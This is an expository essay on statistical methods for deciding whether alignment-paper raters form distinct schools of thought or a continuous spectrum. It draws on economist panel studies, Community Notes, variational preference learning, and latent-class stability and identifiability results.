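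The contest between an inferred group and a rater's own history is a little unusual, because the group is worked out from that history and can't contain any further information about the rater. Its advantage is that it borrows from similar people, which reduces noise. Under simple assumptions, the best estimate of a rater's leaning is a weighted average of the rater's own average and the group's, where the weight on the rater's own average is

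w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of leanings within the group, σ² is the error variance of a single score, and n is the number of scores the rater has given to that kind of paper. Suppose leanings within a group have a standard deviation of one point, and the errors in single scores have a standard deviation of two points. After four scores, the rater's own average gets half the weight, and after twenty it gets 83%. But if leanings within the group have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the rater's own average gets 31% of the weight after twenty scores.

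If a grouping still improves predictions after the model has seen many scores from each person, then the members of each group have very similar rating tendencies, which is part of what makes a group a school of thought. The demographic groups in the 2023 study had stopped improving predictions by the time the model had seen about 17 labels per person, if they ever did.

### How far this applies to alignment raters

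The annotation studies give developers good reason to distrust a declared label that has neither outperformed shuffled labels nor been tested on new raters. They also suggest that a rater's scores on about two dozen papers will probably predict their next score better than a coarse label does. I would put less weight on the second point because of the labels, the panels and the work.

The declared labels in these studies are mostly facts such as age, gender and education, which people didn't choose because of their views on toxic comments. A researcher's answer of "mostly theoretical" is much closer to the judgement the developer wants to predict. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study of labels for sexism and misogyny, by Jiang and colleagues, in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. A self-described school may therefore predict ratings better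 than the declared labels did in the annotation studies. An employer is probably less predictive than a self-described school but more predictive than demographics, since people choose where to work partly for the research and partly for the salary or the city.

Alignment panels also have fewer raters, who each give more scores. Baig and colleagues had only ten researchers, who gave an average of 54 scores each, more than twice as many as the toxicity annotators gave. This favours predicting from a rater's own history, which grows with every score, over predicting from inferred groups, which need many people. It also makes the two methods hard to compare. Hiding a quarter of the 540 scores would leave 135 to predict, and accuracy measured on so few has a standard error of about four percentage points, too large to detect a gain of one or two points.

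Long research outputs may weaken every alternative to the declared label. In the 2025 study's data set with the longest texts, about 95% of them fitted within 232 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words, while the experiment plans in Ye and Benton's study ran to 1,000 words. A theorist may reject a plan because of one assumption in the middle of it. Unless the model can recognise that assumption in other plans, even a long record of the theorist's scores won't help it much to predict the next one.

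A rater's theory can also change with new evidence. Dev gave a small-model experiment a low score because he expected its methods to fail on larger models. If a test on a large model succeeds, he should score similar work higher, and his old scores would then be a poor basis for predicting his new ones. A developer can check for this by hiding each rater's most recent scores instead of a random quarter.

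Even if declared or inferred groups were clearly better at predicting ratings, the developer would learn only how to predict raters. For toxicity labels, that is often the whole aim, because the model is supposed to capture annotators' reactions. In alignment research, a group of raters who all overlook the same kind of error would be very easy to predict, so accurate predictions would not show that their ratings are correct.

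## Separate camps or a continuous spectrum

Every method for inferring groups assumes that there are groups to find. Raters might instead be spread along a scale, say from those who value only experiments to those who value only theory, with many people in between. Any boundary between groups would then be arbitrary, and two raters just on either side of it could agree more with each other than with raters at the far ends of their own groups. Nobody appears to have tested this on alignment raters. The closest comparison comes from economics, where two teams studied the same panel of experts and reached opposite conclusions.

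### One panel of economists, analysed twice

Since 2011, the University of Chicago's business school has regularly asked a panel of economists from seven leading American departments whether they agree with statements about policy. The organisers chose members who differ in age, expertise and politics. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the answers of 41 members to 80 questions to find out whether economists form camps, as in the popular story of a split between free-market "freshwater" departments such as Chicago and more interventionist "saltwater" departments such as Harvard and MIT.

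Gordon and Dahl found a great deal of agreement, with only 6% of answers opposing the consensus. Some members dissented or said they were uncertain more often than chance would explain, but members of a school of thought would also have to dissent on the same questions. So Gordon and Dahl correlated the answers of each of the 820 possible pairs of members, after allowing for how the whole panel had answered each question. The average correlation was 0.083. It was 0.008 higher for pairs who worked in the same department, and also 0.008 higher for pairs with doctorates from the same university, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

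They also searched for camps directly, using two methods. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the most similar people or groups, and a method based on random partitions assigns probabilities to the possible ways of dividing the panel. They found no sign of two or a few camps of roughly equal size. At most, three or four individuals stood apart from the rest and from one another. Monika Piazzesi, who discussed the paper at a conference, tried k-means clustering and found no camps either.

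Finally, they took the questions most likely to divide the panel and labelled one answer to each as the "Chicago price theory" answer. If there were conservative and liberal camps, some members would consistently give that answer and others would reject it. The results were compatible with a panel whose members all had the same probability of giving the Chicago answer (p = 0.70).

Van Gunten and colleagues studied the panel again, using answers up to May 2016. By then the panel had answered nearly 200 questions and gained ten new members, and 47 people had answered enough questions to include. Because of the turnover, the researchers divided the data into two overlapping waves. They used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of questions that accounts for the most variation between people. Each person's score on that combination is their position on a latent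 dimension.

One dimension stood out in both waves, explaining 10–12% of the variance. With about 39 people per wave, an average dimension would explain less than 3%. To check whether chance could produce a dimension this large, the researchers shuffled the answers to each question among the members, which preserves the level of agreement on every question but breaks any link between one person's answers to different questions. In 1,000 shuffles, the first dimension never explained as much of the variance as it did in the real data.

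For the 31 people in both waves, positions on this dimension correlated at 0.85 between waves. A few questions counted in both waves, which probably raised this figure a little. Positions on the second dimension correlated at only 0.41, so the researchers did not try to interpret that dimension.

Economists at one end of the first dimension favoured a higher minimum wage and thought the 2009 bailout of carmakers was worthwhile. Those at the other end favoured school vouchers and thought that laws against reselling tickets hurt consumers. Economists at freshwater departments were more pro-market on average. Political affiliations, such as a post in a Republican administration, accounted for 19% of the variation in position, and adding the type of department where people worked raised this to 43%. The type of department where they had trained made no significant difference. Van Gunten and colleagues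 take this as a sign that departments hire like-minded people rather than passing on a worldview to their students.

Among these economists, then, current employer did help predict opinion, but only once the analyst had sorted the employers into two types.

### Gaps and correlations

Both teams can be right about what their methods found. Researchers use clustering to look for gaps between groups of people, and principal components analysis to look for answers that vary together. If economists are spread evenly from pro-market to interventionist, their answers will be correlated, but there will be no gap dividing the economists into groups.

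Clustering also works poorly when the shared dimension explains little of the variance. Suppose people answer 80 questions, and a single leaning explains 11% of the variance in answers to each question. Clustering compares people by the overall distance between their answers. Two people with the same leaning would typically be 11.9 units apart because of everything else that affects their answers. Two whose leanings differ by two standard deviations would typically be 13.3 units apart. About one time in six, the pair with the same leaning would be further apart than the pair with different leanings.

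Averaging a person's 80 answers works much better, because the other influences mostly cancel out. If the analyst reverses the sign of answers where necessary, so that a high value always indicates the same leaning, the average correlates at about 0.95 with that leaning.

This problem would be just as serious if the leaning divided people into two camps, so Gordon and Dahl's clustering results are weak evidence against camps as well as against a spectrum. Principal components analysis, by contrast, would find a strong first dimension in either case. Van Gunten and colleagues conclude that economists are spread along a spectrum, because many panel members, including people from both types of department, fell in the middle. With 47 people, that is reasonable but not conclusive evidence.

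The two teams also grouped members differently. Gordon and Dahl grouped them by individual department, while Van Gunten and colleagues put Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley on the saltwater side and Chicago, Stanford and Yale on the freshwater side. If each department has the same number of members, 43% of the pairs from different departments come from the same side. Gordon and Dahl's comparison group, pairs from different departments, therefore included many pairs who would be expected to agree, which would make a real difference between the two sides harder to see.

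Gordon and Dahl's test of the "Chicago price theory" answers is harder to reconcile with a spectrum, because people at the pro-market end should have given those answers more often. The choice of questions may explain the result. Of the ten questions most strongly related to the dimension in the first wave, the panel answered five, including those on the minimum wage and the bailouts, after October 2012, when Gordon and Dahl's data end. Gordon and Dahl also had to judge which answer to each question was pro-market, whereas principal components analysis estimates this from the correlations between answers.

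Gordon and Dahl also coded the answers differently, treating "strongly agree" and "agree" as the same answer, while Van Gunten and colleagues scored them as 1.5 and 1. This difference probably matters less. When Van Gunten and colleagues changed how they handled "no opinion", the new positions correlated above 0.98 with the old ones.

### Economists beyond the elite panel

A panel of 47 people chosen for their diversity can't show how economists in general are distributed. Van Gunten later analysed surveys from 2000 and 2011 that went to random samples of the American Economic Association's members. Between a fifth and a third of those sampled replied. The two surveys had 33 propositions in common. The first dimension again ran from free-market to interventionist beliefs, and it explained 31% of the variance in 2000 and 33% in 2011. The propositions' weights on this dimension correlated at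 0.97 between the two surveys, despite the financial crisis in between.

The share of variance that a dimension explains, like the level of consensus, depends heavily on the questions. It was 49% in a different survey designed to test economists' support for free markets, and about 60% when Van Gunten used only the ten propositions most strongly related to the dimension.

Van Gunten also looked for a second dimension separating Keynesian economists from their critics, because their dispute was famous. He selected ten propositions on topics such as inflation and fiscal policy that should have revealed it, but economists' answers to them weren't consistently correlated. A well-known dispute between schools therefore need not appear as a separate dimension in people's opinions.

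The correlational class analysis, which groups people whose answers follow similar patterns, gave less stable results. In 2011 it found two classes. One had 38% of respondents, and their beliefs were closely related, with an average correlation of nearly 0.4. In the other, the average was 0.12, and most members were near the middle of the spectrum. In 2000 it found three classes. One contained people from the centre to the free-market end, another contained people from the centre to the interventionist end, and in the third, beliefs were only weakly related. When Van Gunten combined the first two, which made up 75% of respondents, the strong correlations reappeared.

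He estimates from these results that roughly 40% to 75% of economists hold ideologically consistent beliefs. The lower figure is his finding for 2011 and the higher is for 2000, and he describes both as indicative. The share of consistent economists is unlikely to have nearly halved in eleven years while the dimension itself hardly changed. More plausibly, the method divided much the same spectrum in different places.

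### How a spectrum turns into classes

A latent-class model can also split a continuous spectrum into separate classes. Because it assumes that ratings of different papers are independent within each class (local independence), it can account for a correlation between them only by adding classes, even if the correlation comes from a continuous leaning among raters.

Suppose the members of an alignment panel that rates theoretical papers are spread evenly over five positions, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of approving each paper, so there is no gap between camps. A model with two equal classes, whose members approve each paper with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22, predicts exactly the same frequency for every combination of approvals on three papers. Ratings of three papers therefore couldn't show which description was correct, however large the panel was.

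With four papers, the two descriptions differ slightly.

| Papers approved | Share of raters, spectrum | Share of raters, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 20.6% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 20.6% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 18.9% |

It would take about a thousand raters to detect these differences reliably.

High membership probabilities don't show that a panel has camps either. A rater exactly in the middle approves each paper with probability 0.5. If this rater approves six papers out of ten, the two-class model gives a 93% probability that the rater belongs to the class that favours theory. If the rater approves four, the model gives the same probability for the other class. The rater will approve exactly five, and so remain unclassified, only about a quarter of the time.

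More papers per rater would expose the problem. With forty papers, the two-class model predicts that fewer than 1% of raters will approve between 16 and 24, compared with about 21% if raters lie on the spectrum. Analysts usually respond to such a poor fit by adding a third class, and later perhaps a fourth. If the spectrum is smooth, the data will seem to support more classes as the number of papers grows.

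Classes that fall in the same order on every paper, or in the reverse order on some, could easily be slices of one spectrum. For example, one class might approve most theoretical papers and few experimental ones, another might do the opposite, and a third might be in between on both. Separate schools would be more likely to differ in several unrelated ways.

The choice between classes and dimensions can be close even with good data, as it was in Gollini and Murphy's analysis of votes in the US House of Representatives.

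### The viewpoint scale in Community Notes

A rating system can place raters on a scale without first dividing them into groups. The largest system that does this is Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. The volunteers are members of the public, not experts.

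Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. The last term replaces the school effect in the earlier formula for a rater's score. It multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor, f_u, by the note's, f_n. Both factors are positions on the same continuous scale, so raters in the middle don't need a separate class. For a note at 0.5, the term raises the predicted rating by 0.4 for a rater at 0.8, lowers it by 0.4 for a rater at −0.8, and raises it by only 0.05 for a rater at 0.1.

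The model estimates these positions from the ratings alone, with no data on raters' politics. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together. Fitting penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the leniency and helpfulness terms as for the viewpoint factors. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible before using the other terms, and a note can get a high helpfulness value only if raters across the scale like it.

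Wojcik and colleagues used party labels only afterwards, when they surveyed Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. Democrats found the notes chosen by the model about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The inferred scale had therefore captured a disagreement that mattered to both parties.

They used a single dimension because their data were limited. On about 124,000 ratings, a second dimension reduced the prediction error on withheld ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) repeated the comparison on 55.7 million ratings. A second dimension reduced the error from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third made almost no further difference. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first dimension as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. A panel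 of ten alignment raters supplies only a few hundred scores, so a second dimension could easily go undetected.

Their work also shows why an analyst should judge a dimension by how well it predicts ratings. When they shuffled the ratings so that no real viewpoints remained, the second dimension still accounted for half the variance in the notes' positions, but it didn't help predict withheld ratings. They also estimated raters' positions from their ratings of notes on eight topics, then used those positions to predict their ratings on two other topics, COVID-19 and Ukraine. A second dimension improved these predictions considerably. A developer could check whether positions estimated from alignment raters' scores for interpretability papers predict their scores for theoretical papers.

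A continuous scale can reveal camps if they exist. Andreou and Sirivianos measured this with Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which is calculated from the shape of a distribution. An even spread scores about 0.555, and two separate peaks score higher. (Some lopsided distributions with a single peak also reach 0.555, so it is best to look at a plot as well.)

| Raters | Left–right dimension |
|---|---|
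| All raters in the analysis | 0.378 |
| At least 50 ratings | 0.597 |
| More than 100 ratings | 0.641 |

A population can form separate camps on one dimension and a continuous spectrum on another. On the left–right dimension, the distribution of the whole population seems to have one peak, but the distribution of active raters has two. On the second dimension, even the active raters form a continuous gradient.

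Andreou and Sirivianos attribute the difference between active and less active raters to the model's penalty, which pulls people with few ratings towards zero. Random error can also hide camps. Suppose two equal camps lean by +1 and −1 points, and the errors in single scores have a standard deviation of two points. If each rater scores four papers, the errors in their averages have a standard deviation of one point, and the two peaks merge into one. If each rater scores sixteen papers, there are two clear peaks.

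But active raters may also really be more extreme. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known or inferred party leaning, and found that the most active raters were substantially more polarised than raters overall. About 20% of raters supplied 80% of all ratings, so the raters whose positions the model can estimate best are an unusual minority. An alignment panel would have the same problem if its most committed partisans were also the most willing to read dozens of papers.

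### Placing a rater from a few comparisons

Variational preference learning, introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to reward models. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each person a latent position z, which is a list of numbers. The probability that this person prefers output a to output b is

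P(a preferred to b | z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that depends on the person's position, z. One network, the encoder, takes a few of the person's comparisons as input and estimates a probability distribution for z. A second network uses z to predict the person's other choices. Training improves both networks together, with a penalty that keeps the estimated positions close to a common starting distribution. A new rater receives a position after a few comparisons, without any retraining.

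Poddar and colleagues tested this on language data with simulated users. In one test, half the users preferred the more helpful of two answers and half preferred the more honest one. A small model using the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a single reward model. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, which put the single reward model at a disadvantage.

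The researchers plotted the positions of the two types of user and found two clusters. They had built these types into the data, so the plot isn't evidence of whether human raters form clusters. It shows that a model with continuous positions can recover distinct groups when they exist, even if no one specifies how many there are. A two-class model can't reveal a spectrum in the same way, because it always produces two classes.

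The estimated distribution for z also shows how uncertain a rater's position is, unlike the membership probabilities in the earlier example. Poddar and colleagues used it to choose the comparisons that would reveal the most about a person. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. That would help when the raters are busy experts, although the networks would first need training on comparisons from many people.

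### A test for alignment raters

To tell whether raters form separate camps or a continuous spectrum, a developer would need raters who have all scored the same papers, and enough papers to estimate each rater's leaning precisely. The papers should include theoretical and experimental work that schools might disagree about. A rater's leaning could then be half the difference between their average scores for theoretical and experimental papers, measured relative to the panel. Taking the difference also removes the effect of a rater's overall severity.

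The first step, as in the comparison of declared and inferred groups, is to check whether a leaning estimated from each rater's scores on half the papers improves predictions of their scores on the other half. If it doesn't, there is no reason to look for camps or a spectrum in that leaning.

The next step is to divide the raters into two classes using the first half of the papers, then check within each class whether raters nearer the extreme on that half are also nearer the extreme on the second. They should be if the classes are slices of a spectrum. If the classes are real and their members think alike, a rater's leaning on the first half should not help predict their leaning on the second once their class is known.

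Suppose the standard deviation is one point for leanings and two points for errors in single scores, and each half contains twenty papers. A spectrum would then produce a correlation of roughly 0.6 within each class, while two uniform camps would produce almost none. About 23 raters would usually be enough to detect that correlation. A panel like Baig and colleagues' would therefore be limited more by its number of raters than by how much each one has to read.

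A correlation within the classes rules out uniform camps, but real camps may contain both moderates and extremists, so the developer should also count the raters in the middle. Suppose the camps are centred on +1 and −1, and leanings within each have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. After forty papers, only about 6% of raters would have an estimated leaning within a third of a point of zero. On a spectrum with the same overall spread, about 20% to 25% would. In a panel of forty, that is two or three people if there are camps and eight to ten if there is a spectrum. In a panel of ten, the expected numbers would be about one and two, too close to tell apart.

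The panel's recruitment can also create a gap. If a developer invites five people from an institute that does only theory and five from a laboratory that does only experiments, the test will probably find two camps. They would be real camps on that panel, but many researchers outside it could fall between them. The developer would need to repeat the test with raters recruited elsewhere before treating the two groups as the field's schools of thought.

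## Whether the same groups come back

If a latent-class model divides a panel into two groups, a second analysis may not find the same two. Stability is the degree to which repeated analyses find the same groups. Stable groups aren't necessarily schools of thought, because a program may split a continuous spectrum near the middle every time, and a model without a severity term will reliably separate strict raters from lenient ones. But a developer can't sensibly base rewards on groups that disappear when one more rater joins, even if the field contains schools and there is too little data to detect them.

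### What can change between analyses

Groups can change for six reasons, and a developer can test each one separately.

| What changes | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Starting values | Refit the same ratings from many random starting points |
| Raters | Leave out some raters and refit, or recruit a second panel |
| Papers | Fit the model separately to two halves of the papers |
| Missing ratings | Compare papers that raters chose with papers the developer assigned |
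| Number of classes | Refit with one class more and one class fewer |
| Raters' opinions | Ask the same raters to score some of the same papers again |

Starting values are the easiest to deal with, because testing them takes only computing time. Studies vary widely in how many they use. *Evidence of symptom profiles consistent with posttraumatic stress disorder*, a study of trauma survivors, used 500 random sets, while *Disentangling food addiction–related symptom profiles in anorexia nervosa* used ten. According to *Latent class regression improves the predictive acuity and clinical utility*, a study of heart patients, the highest likelihood should recur many times across starts. If it doesn't, the analyst needs more starts, or the model doesn't suit the data. Readers often can't check this. *A systematic scoping review of latent class analysis* examined eight studies of physical activity,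 and none reported the number of starting values.

If repeated runs reach the same likelihood, the program has probably found the best fit to these ratings, but other raters or papers could still produce different groups. The economists' positions on their main dimension were consistent across mostly different questions, which is a stricter test, but those were positions on a scale, not groups.

### Swapped labels and changed membership

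Suppose one run puts raters 1 to 4 in class 1 and raters 5 to 8 in class 2, and the next run does the reverse. The groups are the same, and only their numbers have changed. With r classes there are r! ways to number them (two for two classes, six for three), and all fit the ratings equally well. If raters 4 and 5 swap classes, however, the developer has a different account of who judges research alike.

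Averaging over runs without first matching the classes gives misleading results if the labels have swapped. A rater with a 0.99 probability of belonging to class 1 in one run and 0.01 in the next would average 0.5, so the rater's class would seem uncertain, even though both runs group that rater with the same colleagues.

The adjusted Rand index avoids the problem by counting pairs of raters instead of comparing labels:

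ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. M is the number of pairs together in a grouping, averaged over the two groupings. E is the value of S expected by chance, which is the number of pairs together in the first grouping times the number together in the second, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones average 0.

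Eight raters form 28 pairs, and a split into two fours puts 12 of them together. If a second analysis exchanges one rater from each group, each new group keeps three old members, who form three pairs. So S = 6, M = 12 and E = 12 × 12 / 28 = 5.14, which gives

ARI = (6 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = 0.125

Because group labels don't matter, at least four of the eight raters keep their place in any two splits into groups of four. This is why the score is only 0.125 even though six raters kept their place. There are only 35 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and comparing them with the first split gives only three possible scores.

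| Raters exchanged from each group | Number of splits | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 16 | 0.125 |
| Two | 18 | −0.167 |

Exchanging three raters has the same effect as exchanging one and swapping the labels. A random split would score 0.125 or better in 17 cases out of 35, so on a panel of eight this result is no evidence of stability. On a larger panel, a result with the same proportion of movers is stronger evidence. If 40 raters form two groups of 20 and five from each group change places, the index is 0.23, and a random split would do as well only about four times in a thousand.

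### How much noise to expect

Suppose two raters from the same school would agree on 70% of papers in the long run, and they have both approved or rejected the same ten. The standard error of their observed agreement is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.145

Observed agreement anywhere from 40% to 100% would therefore be unsurprising. If two raters from different schools would agree on 50% of papers, they will appear to agree at least as much as the first pair about 24% of the time. A clustering program that uses these figures will often put people in the wrong group, and it will misplace different people when the papers change.

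A latent-class model uses the ratings more efficiently, but it needs many raters. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* found recommended minimums of 300, 400 and 500 people. The anorexia study suggests that 100 to 200 may be enough for a simple model with very distinct classes. *Profiles of teacher–child interaction quality in groups of 3-year-old children* cites both a suggested minimum of 30 and a rule of 2^k people for k questions, which would mean 1,024 raters for ten papers.

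These rules of thumb are mostly for surveys with few questions, and a panel whose members each score dozens of papers may need fewer people. But Baig and colleagues had ten researchers, and even AE Studio's survey, with about 125 respondents, would fall short of most of these figures.

### Choosing the number of classes

An extra class nearly always improves the fit, if only by absorbing some noise, so analysts need a rule for when to stop adding classes. Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter:

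AIC = −2ℓ + 2m

BIC = −2ℓ + m ln n

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, m the number of parameters and n the number of raters. AIC is the Akaike information criterion, and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gollini and Murphy used. The analyst picks the number of classes with the lowest AIC or BIC. With ten raters and twenty papers, a second class adds 21 parameters (twenty approval rates and one class share), so the log-likelihood must rise by more than 21 to lower AIC and by more than 24 to lower BIC. The justification for BIC assumes many more than ten raters, so using it on such a panel is little better than following a convention.

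A second approach tests whether one more class improves the fit by more than chance would. The test statistic is twice the rise in log-likelihood. Statisticians normally compare it with a standard table, the chi-squared distribution, but *Latent class profile model with time-dependent covariates* warns against this when two models have different numbers of classes. The smaller model is the larger one with a class share set to zero, and the standard table isn't valid at the edge of the possible values. The bootstrap version replaces the table with simulations:

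1. Fit the model with K classes and the model with K + 1, and calculate the statistic.
2. Simulate many data sets from the fitted K-class model.
3. Fit both models to each simulated data set and calculate the statistic again.
4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

*Coping with online racism* shows how much the simulations matter. Adding a third class gave a statistic of 50.57 (p < .001). Adding a fourth gave 24.80, with a bootstrap p-value of .308, so the study kept three classes. The standard table would have given a p-value of about .0004 for the fourth class. BIC was also lowest at three classes, but AIC was lower at four than at three.

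The criteria sometimes agree even less than that. In *Identifying subgroups of teacher burnout in elementary and secondary schools*, BIC was lowest for three classes, BIC adjusted for sample size was lowest for five, and AIC pointed to more classes than BIC did. BIC may be the best criterion available and still be unreliable. *Evidence of symptom profiles* cites simulations in which it was the best information criterion for finding the correct number of classes, but *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* cites a study of model-based clustering in which the fit indices, including BIC, found the correct number only 42% of the time with 1,000 cases.

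Analysts also use their judgement when choosing the number of classes. In *Exploring associations between early substance use and longitudinal socio-occupational functioning*, a study of 446 young people, the researchers judged three classes best on fit and parsimony, although their table shows lower AIC and BIC for four. They then settled on two, partly because two classes suited their research question. *Coping with online racism* required each class to contain more than 10% of the sample, so that no class would consist of outliers. On a panel of ten, that rule would exclude any school with a single representative.

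The third approach is held-out fit. The analyst hides some ratings, fits models with one, two, three and four classes to the rest, and compares the probabilities they give to the hidden ratings. An extra class that only fits noise will usually make these predictions worse. This is the most relevant of the three tests for a developer, because a reward model has to predict scores on new outputs. But the number of classes that predicts best may not be the number of schools of thought, particularly if raters' views lie on a spectrum.

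### Classes that do not exist

All these methods can find several classes in a population that has only one group. Bauer and Curran demonstrated this in 2002 for growth mixture models, which sort people by how a measurement changes over time and assume that it follows a bell curve within each class. When the measurements didn't follow a bell curve, a model with several classes could fit best even if everyone came from the same population (discussed in Muthén, *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*).

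The same could happen with alignment raters. Suppose they all belong to one school, but their leanings towards theory or experiment follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. Two bell curves fit this shape better than one, improving the log-likelihood by up to 0.072 per rater on average. They need three more parameters, so with n raters BIC falls only if the total improvement exceeds 1.5 × ln n. With 40 raters, the expected improvement is about 3 and the threshold is 5.5, so the analyst would usually settle on one class. With 400 raters, the figures are about 29 and 9, and the analyst would usually report two. The two classes would have the same centre, with moderates in one and both the keenest theorists and the keenest experimentalists in the other.

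Muthén's commentary presents new statistical tests and also recommends substantive checks, such as testing whether poor development in mathematics between grades 7 and 10 predicts dropping out of high school. A developer could similarly check whether raters in different classes give different written reasons for their scores.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove a more general result about Bayesian models that assign a probability to each possible number of classes. If the assumed shape of the classes is exactly right, the probability concentrates on the true number as the data grow. If the shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular finite number tends to zero, because more and more classes are needed to make up for the wrong shape. The proof requires that no finite number of classes reproduces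 the true distribution exactly, although mixtures can come arbitrarily close to it. Setting a maximum number of classes doesn't help much, because the probability then typically concentrates on that maximum.

In their simulations, Cai and colleagues fitted bell-curve classes to between 50 and 10,000 data points. The estimated number of classes settled on the right number when the data came from one or two bell curves. It kept rising with more data when the data came from Laplace distributions, or when just 1% of the data from two bell curves was contaminated. On gene activity in mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells but more types with more cells.

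When raters only approve or reject papers, the estimated number of classes can't grow forever, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces* (Montúfar, 2010) shows that 2^(N−1) classes can reproduce any distribution of answers to N yes-or-no questions, which means 512 classes for ten papers. But that limit is so high that a developer who expanded a panel from 40 raters to 400 could still see the number of classes rise without any change in how the field judges research.

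Cai and colleagues accept that estimates from a limited sample may be useful if the analyst allows for how they depend on sample size. One way to do this is to refit the model to random halves and quarters of the panel. If the number of classes keeps rising with the number of raters, the developer shouldn't treat it as the number of schools.

### What identifiability guarantees

A model is identifiable if only one set of class shares and approval rates could have produced the overall pattern of ratings, apart from swapped labels. The model isn't identifiable if raters judge only one paper. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two equally large classes that say yes with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Half of all answers will be yes, as they would be if one class always said yes and the other always said no.

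More papers remove the ambiguity. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove that a model with r classes and p yes-or-no items is generically identifiable if

p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. Three papers are enough for two classes, five for three or four classes, and seven for five to eight. Scores with more possible values need fewer papers. "Generically" means that the exceptions are special combinations of values that make up a negligible part of all the possibilities. If two classes have identical approval rates, for instance, nothing determines how many raters belong to each.

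Counting unknowns cannot safely replace the theorem. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes-or-no questions. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies to estimate them from, but infinitely many solutions fit equally well.

Under the theorem, three papers are enough to find two schools if the analyst knows the exact frequency of every combination of approvals. Three papers have eight possible combinations. If all were equally common, ten raters would supply an average of 1.25 per combination, with a standard error of about one rater. Classes with similar but not identical approval rates are identifiable in theory but very hard to separate in practice. Gordon and colleagues show that guaranteeing identification of k classes in every case where the classes are sufficiently distinct takes 2k − 1 items, and that the number of people required grows exponentially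 with k.

The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known and that ratings are independent within each class. If these assumptions fail, a solution can be unique and still wrong. The raters in the earlier panel with five evenly spaced positions didn't form two classes, but their ratings of three papers matched a two-class model perfectly. By this theorem, no other two-class model would generally match those ratings.

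Models that place raters on a scale have a similar limitation. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) show that when the distribution of people can take many shapes, some other combination of parameters and shape almost always produces exactly the same data. However, the range of possible answers shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of items, so the problem is largely solved if each rater rates many papers.

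### Raters who choose their own papers

Experts prefer to review work in their own field, and a developer who can get only a little of the experts' time may let them. The pattern of who rated what can then look like a division into schools of thought.

Suppose every rater would approve any paper with probability 0.5. The developer assigns raters papers from outside their field but lets them choose papers within it. After skimming the abstracts in their field, raters choose 80% of the papers they would approve and 20% of those they would reject. Theorists will then approve 80% of the theoretical papers they rate and 50% of the experimental ones, and experimentalists will do the reverse. Given enough of these ratings, a latent-class model would find two classes with opposite preferences, although all the raters have the same standards. More ratings of this kind would make the false classes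 more stable.

Entering unread papers as rejections would be worse still, because the model would then group raters mainly by what they had read.

A different problem arises if raters score only papers in their own field, so that theorists and experimentalists have no papers in common. If the model finds two classes of equal size in each field, there are two ways to pair the theorist classes with the experimentalist classes, and both fit the ratings equally well. Swapping the labels within one field then isn't harmless, because it changes which theorists are grouped with which experimentalists.

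Raters who read different papers will have different averages, even if nobody chose the papers deliberately. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 34% of the variance in annotators' scores, and differences between annotators for only 1%. If each annotator had scored a different set of ten questions, chance differences in the questions they got would have contributed about three times as much to the variation in their averages as real differences between annotators (0.034 against 0.011). According to the paper, the result shows that disagreement depends mainly on how difficult a question is, but a large difference between questions' average scores can also mean that annotators agree about which answers are worse.

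Sparse ratings make it harder to tell whether the same groups come back. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of annotator disagreement, notes that methods for inferring a hidden correct label can struggle when each item has few labels. Analysts also often don't report why data are missing. Only three of the eight studies in the physical activity review gave a reason.

### Noise or a change of mind

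If a rater moves from one group to the other after six months, the first assignment may have been a mistake or the rater may have changed their mind. One round of ratings can't show which happened, or whether the raters had lasting disagreements at all.

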